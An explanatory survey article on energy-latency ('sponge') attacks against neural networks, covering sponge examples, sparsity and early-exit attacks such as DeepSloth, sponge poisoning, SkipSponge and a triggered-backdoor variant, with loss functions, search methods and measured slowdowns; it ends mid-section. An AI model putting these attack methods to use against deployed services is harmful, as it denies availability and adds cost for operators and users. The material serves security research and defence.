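# Energy, latency and denial-of-service attacks on neural networks, from spiking networks to language model services

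## What makes one input cost a network more than another

An energy-latency attack is an attempt to make a neural network use more energy, time or money on an input than it ordinarily would. The network's answer may stay the same. These attacks are also called sponge attacks, latency attacks or resource consumption attacks. In computer security, they are classed as threats to availability (whether a system responds when people need it), rather than to the correctness of its results or the secrecy of its data. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) first demonstrated them against neural networks in *Sponge Examples*, using inputs designed to increase the amount of computation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, now has a separate entry for them.

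Inference means running a trained network on a new input. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the results, its activations, to the next layer. In the simplest design, every input of a given size takes the same number of multiplications. A picture of a cat takes as much computation as a picture of a motorway, and an attacker can only add work by sending more pictures or bigger ones. Most deployed systems are less uniform, because engineers have found ways to save work on easy inputs and some networks produce outputs of no fixed length. Shumailov and colleagues named the resulting difference between average and worst-case energy use, for inputs of the same size, the energy gap.

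### Energy and latency

Latency is the time between the arrival of an input and the answer. Energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 300 watts for two seconds uses 600 joules, and one that draws 150 watts for four seconds uses the same energy but takes twice as long to answer. *Dissecting the Carbon-SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving* (2026) multiplied power by time to predict the energy of single steps of language model inference, with an average error of at most 5.6%.

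An overheating chip slows itself down and draws less power, but the job then takes longer, and Shumailov and colleagues note that its total energy use goes up. Whether energy or latency matters depends on the victim. A battery-powered sensor runs out of energy. A car's vision system can fail because of a delay of a few hundred milliseconds, even if the extra electricity is trivial, and a company that rents a language model by the token may notice only a larger bill.

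### Where the cost depends on the input

Many networks pass their activations through a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Multiplying by zero is unnecessary, so some specialised chips skip it and the associated memory access. Activation sparsity is the share of a network's internal values that are zero, and an input that lowers it makes these chips do more work. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard code on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally does not skip scattered zeros, so an attacker may gain nothing on those machines. Work depends even more on activity in spiking neural networks, whose neurons send discrete pulses and otherwise stay silent, so the amount of computation rises with the number of pulses.

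Some networks do more computation on some inputs than on others. An early-exit network can produce its output at several depths, and it stops at the first exit where its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose a clear photograph normally exits after 4 of 20 layers. An attacker who alters it to lower the confidence at every exit, perhaps without changing the final label, makes the network run all 20 layers, which is about five times the work. Networks that skip layers or discard uninformative parts of an image have the same weakness.

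Object detectors can also be slowed by the processing that follows their layers. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes for each object, and a later step, non-maximum suppression, compares the boxes with one another and deletes duplicates. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so in the worst case ten times as many boxes require about a hundred times as many comparisons. An image that produces thousands of false boxes can therefore greatly increase the work in this step, even though the detector's layers do the same amount of work as usual.

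The work a language model does depends on the number of tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. Common words are often one token, while rare strings break into several. In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, the word "Athazagoraphobia" splits into 4 tokens, but a version with one mistyped letter splits into 7, though both have 16 characters. Attackers have more room to increase the number of output tokens, because the model determines how many it writes.

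### How a language model handles a request

A language model processes a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which the serving system stores in memory as the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each step reads the weights and the whole cache again before adding one more entry. Prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy, but during decode they mostly wait for data from memory. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that, as a result, prefill draws high power briefly, while decode draws less power over many steps.

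*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) explains that decode continues until the model produces a special end-of-sequence token (EOS). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including EOS. If the probability of EOS were a constant 1%, answers would average 100 tokens; at 0.025% they would average 4,000. Real probabilities vary with the text, but the arithmetic shows how much a small change in the probability of EOS can affect the length of an answer. An answer also ends if it reaches the output cap, the largest number of tokens that the service lets the model write for one request.

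Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured the energy of inference on one Nvidia A100 GPU. When they fixed the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, the energy stayed at about 440 joules, within 2%. When they fixed the prompt and lengthened the answer, energy rose almost perfectly linearly, by about 1.72 joules per token. If the line holds that far, a 100-token answer uses about 166 joules and a 4,000-token answer nearly 6,900. On this evidence, an attacker who wants to waste electricity would do better to elicit long answers than to send long prompts.

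That conclusion is limited because 2,048 tokens is a modest prompt by present standards. *The Real Cost of Context* (2026) tested prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and argues that prefill matters more as systems feed models longer documents. This is because every token attends to the tokens before it during prefill, so the work of attention grows with the square of the prompt's length.

The KV cache also takes up memory. Going by the dimensions that Wang and colleagues list for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each token takes 57,344 bytes, because the cache stores a key and a value for each of 4 heads in each of 28 layers, and each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers. A request with 100 tokens of prompt and answer uses about 6 megabytes, and one with 4,000 uses about 230. Many users' requests share one GPU's memory and often run together in a batch, so one person's long answer can take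 up room that others need. Wang and colleagues found that larger batches produce more tokens per second overall, up to a point, but each step takes longer for everyone in the batch.

### Work per request instead of volume

The familiar way to knock a service offline is to flood it. The network company Cloudflare (2026) blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, 251 of them above a terabit per second. Defenders meet floods with spare capacity and with filters on the rate and size of traffic. An energy-latency attack can pass those filters, as Gu and colleagues stress, because it may consist of a single well-formed request of ordinary size. Its leverage is the work that the request causes inside the machine. (An attacker can of course send many such requests, and then the two methods compound.)

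Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, described an older attack of this kind on ordinary software. It targets the hash table, which files each item in a numbered bucket computed from the item itself. Items normally spread across the buckets, so finding one is quick. If an attacker picks items that all land in one bucket, the program must compare each new item with every item already there, and the total work grows with the square of the number of items. The programming language Perl took almost two hours to load such a list, but only two seconds to load a list of strings designed to collide in a different version of Perl, which were harmless to this one.

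Regular expressions, the patterns programs use to search text, have a similar weakness. When an attempt to match a pattern fails, many engines go back and try another way of splitting the text. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, counted the steps for one simple pattern and found 23 for a string of 3 characters and 555 for a string of 22. A rule containing a pattern of this sort, written by Cloudflare's own engineers, exhausted the company's processors worldwide and took the service down for 27 minutes. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, notes that the well-known outages of this type were accidents, and that a deliberate attack needs a backtracking engine, a vulnerable pattern and a way for the attacker's text to reach it. *Regular Expression Denial of Service Induced by Backreferences* (2026) identifies a further class of slow patterns that existing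 detectors cannot catch.

Attacks on neural networks closely resemble these older attacks but differ in two ways. First, a programmer can prove how slow a hash table or a pattern matcher can get, whereas most work on neural networks only finds inputs that take a lot of time or energy, so Gu and colleagues avoid calling them "worst case". Second, the older attacks can be prevented by replacing the vulnerable component. Crosby and Wallach showed that a better family of hash functions removes the problem, and Cloudflare planned to move to a pattern engine with guaranteed running time. Developers can't remove a language model's ability to write long answers in the same way, because some questions need them.

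### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights, and can use them to calculate which small changes to an input would make the model use more energy or time, then make those changes. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, but can still learn a lot by timing the replies. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

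In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input on a model whose weights are available and then sends it to a different model, hoping it works there too. Shumailov and colleagues separately considered the hardest case, a "blind" attacker who can neither inspect the target nor time its responses beforehand and so relies entirely on transfer.

Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks as needing only black-box access, but most published attacks have needed more. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) tabulates 21 attacks or variants that act on a model already in use, classes 18 as white-box, and marks only six of those as transferring to other architectures. A white-box result is still useful evidence of how bad an attack could get, and the white-box assumption is realistic for models with public weights. It is weaker evidence about a closed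 commercial service.

### The amplification factor

Papers in this field usually sum up an attack in one number, the amplification factor, which is the cost under attack divided by the cost of comparable ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues define it for any measure M (tokens, operations, seconds or joules) as

amplification factor = M(attack input) ÷ median of M over matched ordinary inputs

where "matched" means the same model, settings and hardware, and a similar task. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the unaltered original takes the place of the median. Crosby and Wallach's Perl test, with its harmless list of similar colliding strings, is a good example of a fair comparison.

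The factor by which an attack increases output depends heavily on the typical answer length used as the baseline. If an attack makes a model write 4,000 tokens, the factor is 40 against a typical answer of 100 tokens and 4 against one of 1,000, though the attack uses the same electricity in both cases. The factor also depends on the output cap. If the cap was 4,000 tokens, raising it to 8,000 may double the factor without any improvement in the attack. Gu and colleagues therefore advise reading such figures as facts about the deployment as much as about the attack.

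Some published ratios differ from the amplification factor used here because they compare the length of the output with the length of the attacker's own prompt. ReasoningBomb, an attack on models that write out long reasoning, reported a ratio of 286.7 on this measure. The same attack produced 6 to 7 times as many tokens as ordinary queries. Network engineers also use "amplification" for the ratio of reply to query, in attacks where a small forged request triggers a large response aimed at the victim.

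Nor can anyone convert a factor for one measure into a factor for another. Gu and colleagues collect cases where a single attack has several:

- Groundswell, an attack on object detectors, raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, or 188 times. The time per image went from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, 2.7 times.
- SlowTrack slowed the object-tracking stage of a driving system 453.8 times on average and the whole vision pipeline 28.4 times.
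- DrainCode made a coding assistant's outputs 3 to 10 times longer, but latency rose by 85% and energy by 49%.

SlowTrack's results can be explained by the share of total time each stage takes. If a stage takes 1 of 50 milliseconds, slowing it a hundredfold only about triples the total, to 149 milliseconds. For language models, energy tracks token counts less closely than the linear relationship on one GPU suggests. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) notes that how a server batches requests changes the energy each one uses. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) does not infer joules from token counts because tokens are "workload units, not universal compute units".

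Even two measurements in joules may include different things. Wang and colleagues subtract the power that the GPU draws when idle, which is reasonable if the aim is to isolate the energy used by a request. But if a chip draws 50 watts when idle, 60 on an ordinary input and 80 under attack, and both inputs run for the same length of time, the attack raises total energy by a third and triples the energy that remains after subtracting idle power.

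## From 2020: the first attacks on energy and latency

In mid-2020, two groups described attacks that increase the energy or time a neural network needs to process an input. Shumailov and colleagues, most of them at the University of Cambridge, posted their work on sponge examples (inputs crafted to make a model do unusually much work) on 5 June. They searched for both text and image inputs of this kind and put no condition on the model's answer. *Sparsity Turns Adversarial*, by Krithivasan, Sen and Raghunathan (2020) at Purdue University, described a narrower attack, which altered ordinary images and required the network to give each altered image the same label as the original. They had submitted the paper to a journal in April and revised it that June.

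Sponge examples made translation models use about 30 times as much energy, but the same group's images took only a few percent more energy to process than ordinary photographs.

### Two ways to raise the cost

Shumailov and colleagues had two hypotheses about why inputs of the same size take different amounts of energy and time. One was that they need different amounts of computation. Without changing the number of characters, an attacker can use rare or misspelt strings to raise the number of input tokens, and can look for strings that lead to long translations. The two effects multiply because a translation model uses all the input tokens again for each token it generates. Doubling both the input and output tokens roughly quadruples the computation in the steps that use both.

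The second hypothesis was that, on chips that skip or compress zeros, an input that produces fewer zero activations takes more work to process. An attacker can at most remove the whole saving from activation sparsity, whereas output length is limited only by the output cap.

The group used two kinds of search to find sponge examples. The first, a genetic algorithm, starts with a pool of random sentences or images, measures how much energy or time the model needs to process each, and keeps the top 10% as parents. It makes new sentences by joining the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and new images by mixing the pixels of two parents at random. It then changes a few words or pixels and measures again. With access to the weights, the program can estimate each candidate's energy use by counting operations, while a black-box attacker measures time or energy instead. The group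 ran pools of 1,000 candidates for 1,000 rounds, though almost all the searches levelled off within 100. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues point out that such a black-box search can take prohibitively long, partly because the target responds more slowly as the candidates improve.

The second search used gradients, which tell a white-box attacker how each pixel affects a chosen quantity. Here the quantity to maximise was

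Σ ‖aₗ‖₂

where aₗ is the list of activations in layer l and ‖aₗ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Larger activations overall should mean fewer zeros. The group applied this search only to images, because text changes in whole tokens and has no gradient to follow.

They measured energy on an Intel processor and an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti, using the manufacturers' energy readings, and also built a simulator of a chip that skips zeros. The simulator counts multiplications and memory accesses and assigns a fixed energy to each: 3.7 picojoules for a multiplication and 1,950 for fetching a 32-bit value from main memory. One fetch uses as much energy as about 527 multiplications.

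### Thirty times the energy for a short sentence

The following amplification factors come from the white-box genetic search, measured on the GPU against ordinary text of the same length.

| Task and input length | Random strings, energy | Sponge examples, energy | Sponge examples, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, 50 characters | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Resolving pronouns, 50 characters | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
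| English to French, 15 characters | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German (2016), 15 characters | 1.6 | 27.8 | 24.2 |
| English to German (2018), 15 characters | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian, 15 characters | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

In the worst case, a 15-character input to a translator used 875 joules, where an ordinary one used 28. The grammar task returns a single judgement, so an attacker can only add input tokens, and even the best sponge examples roughly doubled the energy. The translators write their answers token by token, and most of them did far worse. Later attacks on text therefore concentrated on output length, which is the stronger lever. (The pronoun task is an exception, since it writes no text and still reached 26.6.)

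Random strings also break into many tokens, so on some tasks an attacker could get much of the effect without any search.

In the first version of the paper, Shumailov and colleagues reported larger effects, with attacks raising energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The difference seems to come mostly from the baseline. In the first version, the simulator gave 4.3 millijoules for an ordinary 15-character input to the grammar task and 87 for the best sponge examples, a factor of 20. In the revised version, the figures are 505 and 584, a factor of 1.16. The sponge examples add about 80 millijoules in both versions, but the revised simulator apparently includes about 500 millijoules per input that the first one left out, which lowers the ratio.

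Sponge examples were much less effective when transferred to other models than in the white-box attack. The group crafted them on one English-to-German model, where they used 34 to 41 times the normal energy, depending on the hardware. On three other translators, the same examples used 1.8 to 2.8 times the normal energy. Random strings had done about as well on the GPU in the white-box experiment, using 2.7, 1.4 and 2.8 times the normal energy on those three models, against 2.8, 1.8 and 2.7 for the transferred sponges, so a blind attacker seems to gain little from searching for sponge examples.

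### The test on a commercial translator

The best-known result in the paper is a black-box attack on Microsoft's Azure translation service. The attackers knew nothing about the model and guided the genetic search by response time alone. They ran the search four times, each time with a pool of 500 inputs of 50 characters over 50 rounds, or about 25,000 queries per run. All four runs found very slow inputs. Ordinary inputs took 1 millisecond on average, while the worst sponge example took 6 seconds, 6,000 times as long. Some translations ran to thousands of characters.

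The 6-second response time is more informative than the 6,000-fold increase, because the baseline of 1 millisecond looks too low for a neural translator. On Shumailov and colleagues' own GPU, ordinary sentences took between 53 and 253 milliseconds. They suspected that Azure cached earlier translations, because inputs that had been slow became fast when the search tried them again. If caching also sped up the ordinary inputs, the baseline was partly the time it takes to look up a stored answer. Against a baseline of 50 milliseconds, 6 seconds would be a 120-fold increase, which is still large. The group had no way to measure Azure's energy use, so their suggestion that it also rose by a factor of thousands is an extrapolation.

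The researchers sent one input at a time, at night in the data centre's time zone, and reported their findings to Microsoft. As a defence, they proposed cutting off any request that exceeds an energy limit, which would be set by measuring ordinary inputs before deployment.

### The sparsity attack on images

Krithivasan and colleagues set themselves a harder task with images. Their altered image had to produce fewer zeros and keep its label, and in the stricter version of the attack the change also had to be too small for a person to notice. They minimised the loss

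L(x) = −(1/k) Σ tanh(βa) + c · L_label(x)

where the sum runs over all activations a in the network and k is the number of neurons. The function tanh(βa) is 0 when an activation is 0 and, if β is large, close to 1 when the activation is even slightly positive. The sum is therefore a smooth count of the non-zero activations, and an optimiser can follow its gradient, which it can't do with an ordinary count. The second term penalises any move away from the label that the network gave the original image, whether or not that label was correct. The constant c sets the balance between the two.

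Keeping the label barely weakened the attack. On a network that reads handwritten digits, setting c to zero reduced activation sparsity by a factor of 1.85, with a 70% drop in accuracy. With c at 0.3, the factor was 1.83 and accuracy didn't fall. The attack pushes many activations from just below zero to just above it. Such small values hardly affect the network's answer, but the chip must still process them.

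The researchers tested four image classifiers in a simulation of Cnvlutin, an accelerator that skips zeros. When they limited the size of the alteration, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.25 and latency rose by 19% on average. When they allowed any alteration that kept the label, sparsity fell by a factor of 1.70 and latency rose by 48% on average, and by 59% in the worst case. Latency rises as sparsity falls because the chip can skip fewer multiplications. For example, if half of a network's activations are zero, reducing that share by a factor of 1.7 leaves 29% zeros. The non-zero share rises from 50% to 71%, so the chip does about 1.4 times as many multiplications.

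The paper's largest figure, an increase of up to 1.99 times, is for the energy-delay product. This is energy multiplied by time, so it counts the slowdown twice. Dividing the average increases in this product by the average increases in latency suggests that energy rose by roughly 11% when alterations were limited and 21% when they were not.

These effects are small compared with those on translation, but they can matter when a system has a fixed deadline. Krithivasan and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has 600 milliseconds to notice an obstacle. In that time, the simulated accelerator normally processes about 30 frames, but only 21 under attack.

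For the black-box case, they crafted images on a substitute network and used them to attack other networks. The images reduced sparsity to within 10 to 12% of the white-box result, but they didn't preserve the labels, and accuracy fell by nearly 60%. A second attack restored the original labels by querying the target repeatedly, and latency then rose by 24 to 50%. This extra step was slow, increasing the time to craft each image from 0.18 to 4.2 minutes on one small network.

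Simple defences did little. Setting small activations to zero weakened the attack's effect on sparsity by only 6 to 8%, even when it lowered accuracy by 5%, and coarser pixels or stronger image compression did no better. These tests also favoured the defender, because the attacker did not try to adapt.

### How much more can an image cost?

Shumailov and colleagues found a much smaller effect on larger, standard image classifiers. Their sponge images used 1 to 3% more energy than photographs in the simulator. In the first version of the paper, they reported an increase of up to 8%, but that was relative to random noise. For MobileNet, a network designed for phones, the simulated energy use was 80.8 millijoules for noise, 85.1 for a photograph and 87.5 for the best sponge image. The sponge image therefore used 8% more energy than noise and 3% more than a photograph, which is the kind of input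 such a network normally receives.

On ResNet-18, another standard classifier, the simulated chip already used 87% as much energy on photographs as a chip that skips no zeros, so removing every zero would raise energy use by only about 15%. An attack could raise it more on the networks in the Purdue experiments, where 48 to 74% of activations were zero. The Purdue loss also counted non-zero activations, while the Cambridge loss rewarded large ones. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the two papers' results.

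The image effect nearly vanished on real hardware. Shumailov and colleagues measured an increase of 1.5% on a CPU, and needed 100 to 300 measurements of each type of input to confirm it. GPU readings varied by more than 15% with temperature and other conditions, so the team could not evaluate the effect there.

Four years later Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, explained what the searches had been finding. The sponge images were mostly flat patches of colour, and so were the photographs that produced the fewest zeros. The cause is a sequence of three steps that many vision networks repeat. A convolution looks for a small pattern throughout the image, batch normalisation rescales the results, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. After training, the rescaling is fixed, so in the usual case a value x escapes being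 zeroed when

x > μ − βs/γ

where μ and s are the average and spread that the network stored during training, and β and γ are two numbers that it learned. In common networks this threshold is more often below zero than above it. A flat image contains no pattern to find, so the convolution's results cluster tightly around zero, and nearly all of them pass a slightly negative threshold. A detailed image gives widely spread results, and many fall below.

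If flatness is what matters, an attacker doesn't need to search for sponge images. Müller and Quiring generated random, almost uniform images and compared them with images from their own implementations of the two 2020 search methods. On ResNet-18, 59% of the values after ReLU were non-zero for photographs, 67% for both kinds of searched sponge image and 71% for the uniform images. The 2020 methods took between 23 and 136 minutes per image, while generating the uniform images took practically no time. The uniform images also transferred between networks, as would be expected, since all the networks tested have the same three steps.

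Uniform images take little effort to make, but their effect is limited. The filters in the early layers respond to different patterns, so no single image activates them all, and in the deep layers the input has less influence on which activations are zero. On some networks the uniform images did slightly worse than the 2020 searches. Müller and Quiring measured zero activations rather than energy use. In the Cambridge simulator, raising the share of non-zero activations on ResNet-18 from 60% to 69% added 3% to the energy, so if the relationship is roughly linear, the uniform images would add about 4%.

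The one reported failure to reproduce the original results is in *The SkipSponge Attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2024), which left sponge examples out of its comparisons for this reason and because the complete code was not public. The paper doesn't say what results the attempt gave. It mentions a maximum increase of 3% on image classifiers, but that is the original paper's figure, not a new measurement. The complaint is too vague to count for much against the image results, since Müller and Quiring's implementations came within about 0.04 of the published non-zero shares on average. Both the loss of zeros on image classifiers and its small effect on energy look real.

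Most deployed models would not show even that effect. A GPU runs the same instruction on many values at once, typically 32. If half the values are zero and the zeros are scattered at random, the chance that all 32 are zero together is about one in four billion, so the GPU can almost never skip a whole group. Checking values one by one would take about as much work as the multiplications it saved. Some GPUs exploit zeros in the weights, in a regular pattern such as two out of every four, but the weights are fixed before any input arrives, so an attacker can't change them with an image. Krithivasan and colleagues found that even a general-purpose processor with special support for skipping zeros slowed by only 4 to 14%, because it gained less from skipping to begin with. The attack matters most on hardware designed to save work when neurons are inactive, including the spiking chips that later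 work such as *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) considers.

### Planting the cost in the model

An attacker who relies on inputs that require extra computation has to keep sending them, and a service can block a user who repeats the same few. Tampering with the model avoids both problems because it makes everyone's ordinary inputs require extra computation. Gu and colleagues class such tampering as another way to deliver the same attack, because it causes the same kind of extra work inside the network.

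Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks only its accuracy on delivery. The dishonest trainer minimises

Σ L(x, y, w) − λ Σ E(x, w)

where L is the usual training error for an input x with correct label y, w stands for the weights, and E is an approximate count of non-zero activations. Each activation a contributes a²/(a² + σ) to E, which is 0 for a zero and close to 1 for anything well above the small constant σ. The first sum covers all the training data and the second only the part that the attacker controls. A larger λ gives more weight to wasting energy.

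They first tried the measure that Shumailov and colleagues had used for images, but it failed. A network can increase this measure by making the outputs of its active neurons larger, without activating more neurons. The measure also works against the standard training penalty on large weights. The resulting models used between 0.75 and 1.01 times as much energy as clean ones, and the accuracy of one face classifier fell from 77% to 19%.

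With the approximate count, the stronger version of the attack raised energy by 22 to 57% across two architectures and three datasets. The largest increase, by a factor of 1.568, was for the VGG16 network on faces, and that network's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%. The clean version of the network used 62.7% of the energy that a chip without zero-skipping would need, so an attack on its zeros could have raised its energy by a factor of at most about 1.59. Sponge poisoning therefore removed nearly all of the saving from zero-skipping. Giving the attacker 15% of the training samples instead of 5% made little difference.

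Reversing the sign of λ and training further can repair a poisoned model. For the face models, this brought energy below the level of the clean originals. For VGG16 on road signs, it lowered energy only from 95.6% to 91.2% of the maximum, compared with 70.8% for the clean model. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a proper repair takes about as much computation as training a new model, which a customer who outsourced the training probably can't afford. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) extends the attack to phones and similar devices, where energy is more limited.

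SkipSponge, an attack by te Lintelo and colleagues, needs no control of training. The attacker takes a trained network and adjusts its biases, the constants that each layer adds before ReLU. The attack uses a small sample of data, less than 1% of the training set, to find the biases that lead to the most negative values. It then raises them in steps, undoing a step if accuracy falls too far or energy use drops. te Lintelo and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by up to 5 percentage points and increased energy use by 1.4 to 13.1%, with the largest increase on an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images).

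They also reran sponge poisoning on the same models and found energy increases of 0.1 to 38.6%. It raised energy use clearly more than SkipSponge did on most of the image classifiers, but it sometimes reduced accuracy more than Cinà and colleagues had found. The model with the 38.6% increase dropped from 55% accuracy to 44%. Sponge poisoning is also easier to notice than SkipSponge. It raised the share of positive activations in every layer of the network they examined, in places to over 99%, while SkipSponge changed only some layers, often by a few percentage points. Both papers estimated energy with the Cambridge simulator, which models chips that skip every zero, so their figures are not measurements of physical hardware.

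A customer who measured energy as well as accuracy might catch either attack, since both make the model use more energy on ordinary inputs. A backdoor could avoid detection by raising energy use only when an input contains a trigger, such as a particular mark in the corner of an image. The model would then pass any test that lacked the mark. Cinà and colleagues left such a backdoor to future work. Müller and Quiring cite a 2023 demonstration by Chen and colleagues, who planted one in networks that adapt their computation to each input. A trigger can make these networks do work they would normally skip.

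## From 2020: networks that choose how much to compute

Skipping a whole layer saves time on any machine, whereas scattered zeros save none on a GPU. Some networks skip layers on easy inputs, and an attacker who makes an easy input look hard can remove that saving even on ordinary hardware. *ILFO* (Haque, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first attack of this kind, in the same year as the first sponge examples.

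ILFO targets networks that switch off some of their own layers, depending on the input. It alters an image slightly, using the network's intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy the altered image will take. At best, it restored 100% of the operations that the network would have saved. On SkipNet, a well-known network of this type, it restored more than 80%, according to *GradAuto* (2022), which describes a later attack with the same aim. SkipNet skips about half of the computation on an average image, so restoring 80% of the saving raises the computation from about 50% to about 90% of the full network's, a factor of 1.8. Complete restoration would double the computation, and the attack can't go beyond that because there are no more layers to run.

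### Keeping every exit below its threshold

An early-exit network has small classifiers, called exits, attached at several depths. Each exit uses the activations at its depth to assign a probability to every label, and the network stops as soon as the highest probability passes a threshold.

Suppose a 20-layer network has exits after layers 5 and 10. If 60% of images stop at the first exit, 25% stop at the second and 15% run to the end, the average image uses 0.6 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 = 8.5 layers. An attacker who keeps both exits below their thresholds forces every image through all 20 layers, as in a network without exits. This multiplies the average computation by about 2.4, ignoring the small amount used by the exits themselves.

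Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth*, first tried existing attacks that cause wrong labels, and found that these often made early-exit networks faster. One attack cut a network's accuracy from 87% to 1% while making it stop earlier than usual. It stopped early because it was highly confident in its wrong labels, and the exits check only confidence.

Their own attack, DeepSloth, makes the exits as unsure as possible. It looks for a small change v to the image x that minimises

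Σ L(Fᵢ(x + v), u)

where Fᵢ is the list of probabilities at exit i, the sum runs over all the early exits, and u gives every label the same probability. L is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two lists match. With ten labels, a perfect attack would leave each of them at 10%, far below any useful threshold. No pixel may change by more than about 3% of its range.

To measure the damage, Hong and colleagues defined "early-exit efficacy", roughly the average share of the full computation that the exits save. In the example above, it would be about 0.58. They tested four networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and Tiny ImageNet, which is harder. Their main results below cover all of these networks except ResNet-56.

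| Network and images | Efficacy, normal | Efficacy, attacked | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |

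The attack removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits, but the increase in computation depended on how large that benefit was. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, computation rose roughly fourfold, from about 23% of the full network's to 99%. On Tiny ImageNet, where the same type of network had saved less, it rose by a factor of about 1.6.

DeepSloth also lowered accuracy by 75 to 99%, which a victim would probably notice before the slowdown. Hong and colleagues avoided this side effect by changing the target from equal probabilities to ones that slightly favoured the correct label. VGG-16 then kept 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its efficacy still fell to 0.02.

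### What "1.5 to 5 times" means

Crafting a DeepSloth image takes several forward and backward passes through the network, so the attacker does more arithmetic than the victim wastes. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a setting where a missed exit also causes a delay. They split an MSDNet at its first exit and considered a small device that runs the first part and sends an image to the cloud only if the exit's confidence is too low. They put the round trip to the cloud at about 11 milliseconds.

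Normally the device sends 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images to the cloud, so the average delay is about 0.5 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 7.4 for Tiny ImageNet. These averages evidently count only the 11-millisecond round trip, since 5% of 11 is 0.55. Under attack, the device sends 96% and 99.97% of the images, and both averages rise to about 11 milliseconds. The extra traffic can also delay other users of the same cloud model.

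The paper's abstract reports that the attack amplifies latency by 1.5 to 5 times, measured against the attacker's computing time per image (about 2 milliseconds on a Tesla V100 GPU) rather than the victim's normal latency. The attack adds 3.6 milliseconds per image on Tiny ImageNet and 10.5 on CIFAR-10, or about 1.8 and 5.3 times the attacker's computing time. Compared with normal latency, the amplification factor is about 1.5 on Tiny ImageNet and about 20 on CIFAR-10. The abstract's range therefore greatly understates the slowdown on the easier CIFAR-10 images, though it is useful for judging whether the attack is worth the attacker's time.

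An attacker could save that time by crafting one alteration and adding it to every image, but this lowered efficacy by only 3 to 21%, compared with up to 3% for random noise. The attack also transferred weakly between networks. Images crafted on MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, while images crafted on VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet, lowering its efficacy from 0.89 to 0.87. MSDNet images also worked to some extent on SkipNet, even though it has no exits, reducing its average saving from about 50% to 32%.

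The standard defence, training the network on attacked images, helped but reduced efficacy and accuracy on normal images. VGG-16 networks trained against ordinary attacks kept an efficacy of about 0.32 under DeepSloth, but on normal images their efficacy dropped from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61, and their accuracy from 89% to 72%. Training on DeepSloth images alone gave better efficacy, 0.74 on normal images and 0.44 under attack, but accuracy was still 72% and the network lost much of its protection against ordinary attacks.

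Early exits in language networks have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues describe an attack called SAME that slowed networks of the BERT family by up to 5 times. They cite a finding that ordinary attacks on BERT's accuracy also slow it down, the opposite of what Hong and colleagues saw with images.

### Transformers that drop tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Every token adds work in every layer, so some versions drop tokens that seem uninformative, such as patches of plain sky. An attacker can prevent the model from dropping those tokens.

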